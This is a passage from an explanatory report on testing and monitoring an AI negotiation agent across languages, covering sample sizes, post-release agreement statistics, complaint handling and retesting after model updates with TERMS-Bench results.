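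The larger the fall in agreement, the fewer pairs such a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 87.5% to 60%, researchers need about 40 same-norm pairs and 40 mixed ones. Detecting a fall of 10 percentage points would take about 225 of each. It makes sense to use simulation first to find the combinations that fail most often, and then test those with people.

### Checks after release

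Real suppliers will do things that no tester specified. The principal can't see their reservation prices, so it can't calculate joint gain. For each language, it can record how often negotiations end in agreement, how many rounds they take, how much each side concedes and how often suppliers leave after the first offer. Suppose the agent closes 70% of 400 English negotiations in a month and 60% of 400 Korean ones. The 10-point gap is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely cause. But the Korean-speaking suppliers may sell different goods, which could explain the gap. Replaying the same 50 cases in both languages against test counterparts would show whether the agent itself behaves differently.

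Complaints can reveal problems that don't show up in the figures, such as a message that a supplier found humiliating. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the agent is treating people well, because a seller it dropped after one message may not know there is anything to complain about. The principal should give counterparts a way to reach a person who speaks their language, and read a random sample of failed negotiations whether or not anybody complains.

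Each model update requires a new test, because a newer version can be worse at bargaining. On TERMS-Bench, the average share of the gain rose from 0.531 with GPT-5.4 to 0.606 with GPT-5.5, but fell from 0.694 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.660 with Claude Opus 4.7. In the component sale, a drop of that size would cost the buyer $1.02 of the $30 on each unit, or $510 on an order of 500.

The principal should keep the agent on one model version, test any new version against it on the same scenarios, and switch only if the new one breaches no limits and the cost of mixing has not grown. Some scenarios should stay hidden from whoever writes the agent's instructions, because repeatedly adjusting the instructions to known scenarios will raise the scores on those scenarios more than it improves the agent. A counterpart's provider can also update its model without notice, so a sudden change in the monthly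 figures is a reason to retest even when the principal has changed nothing.
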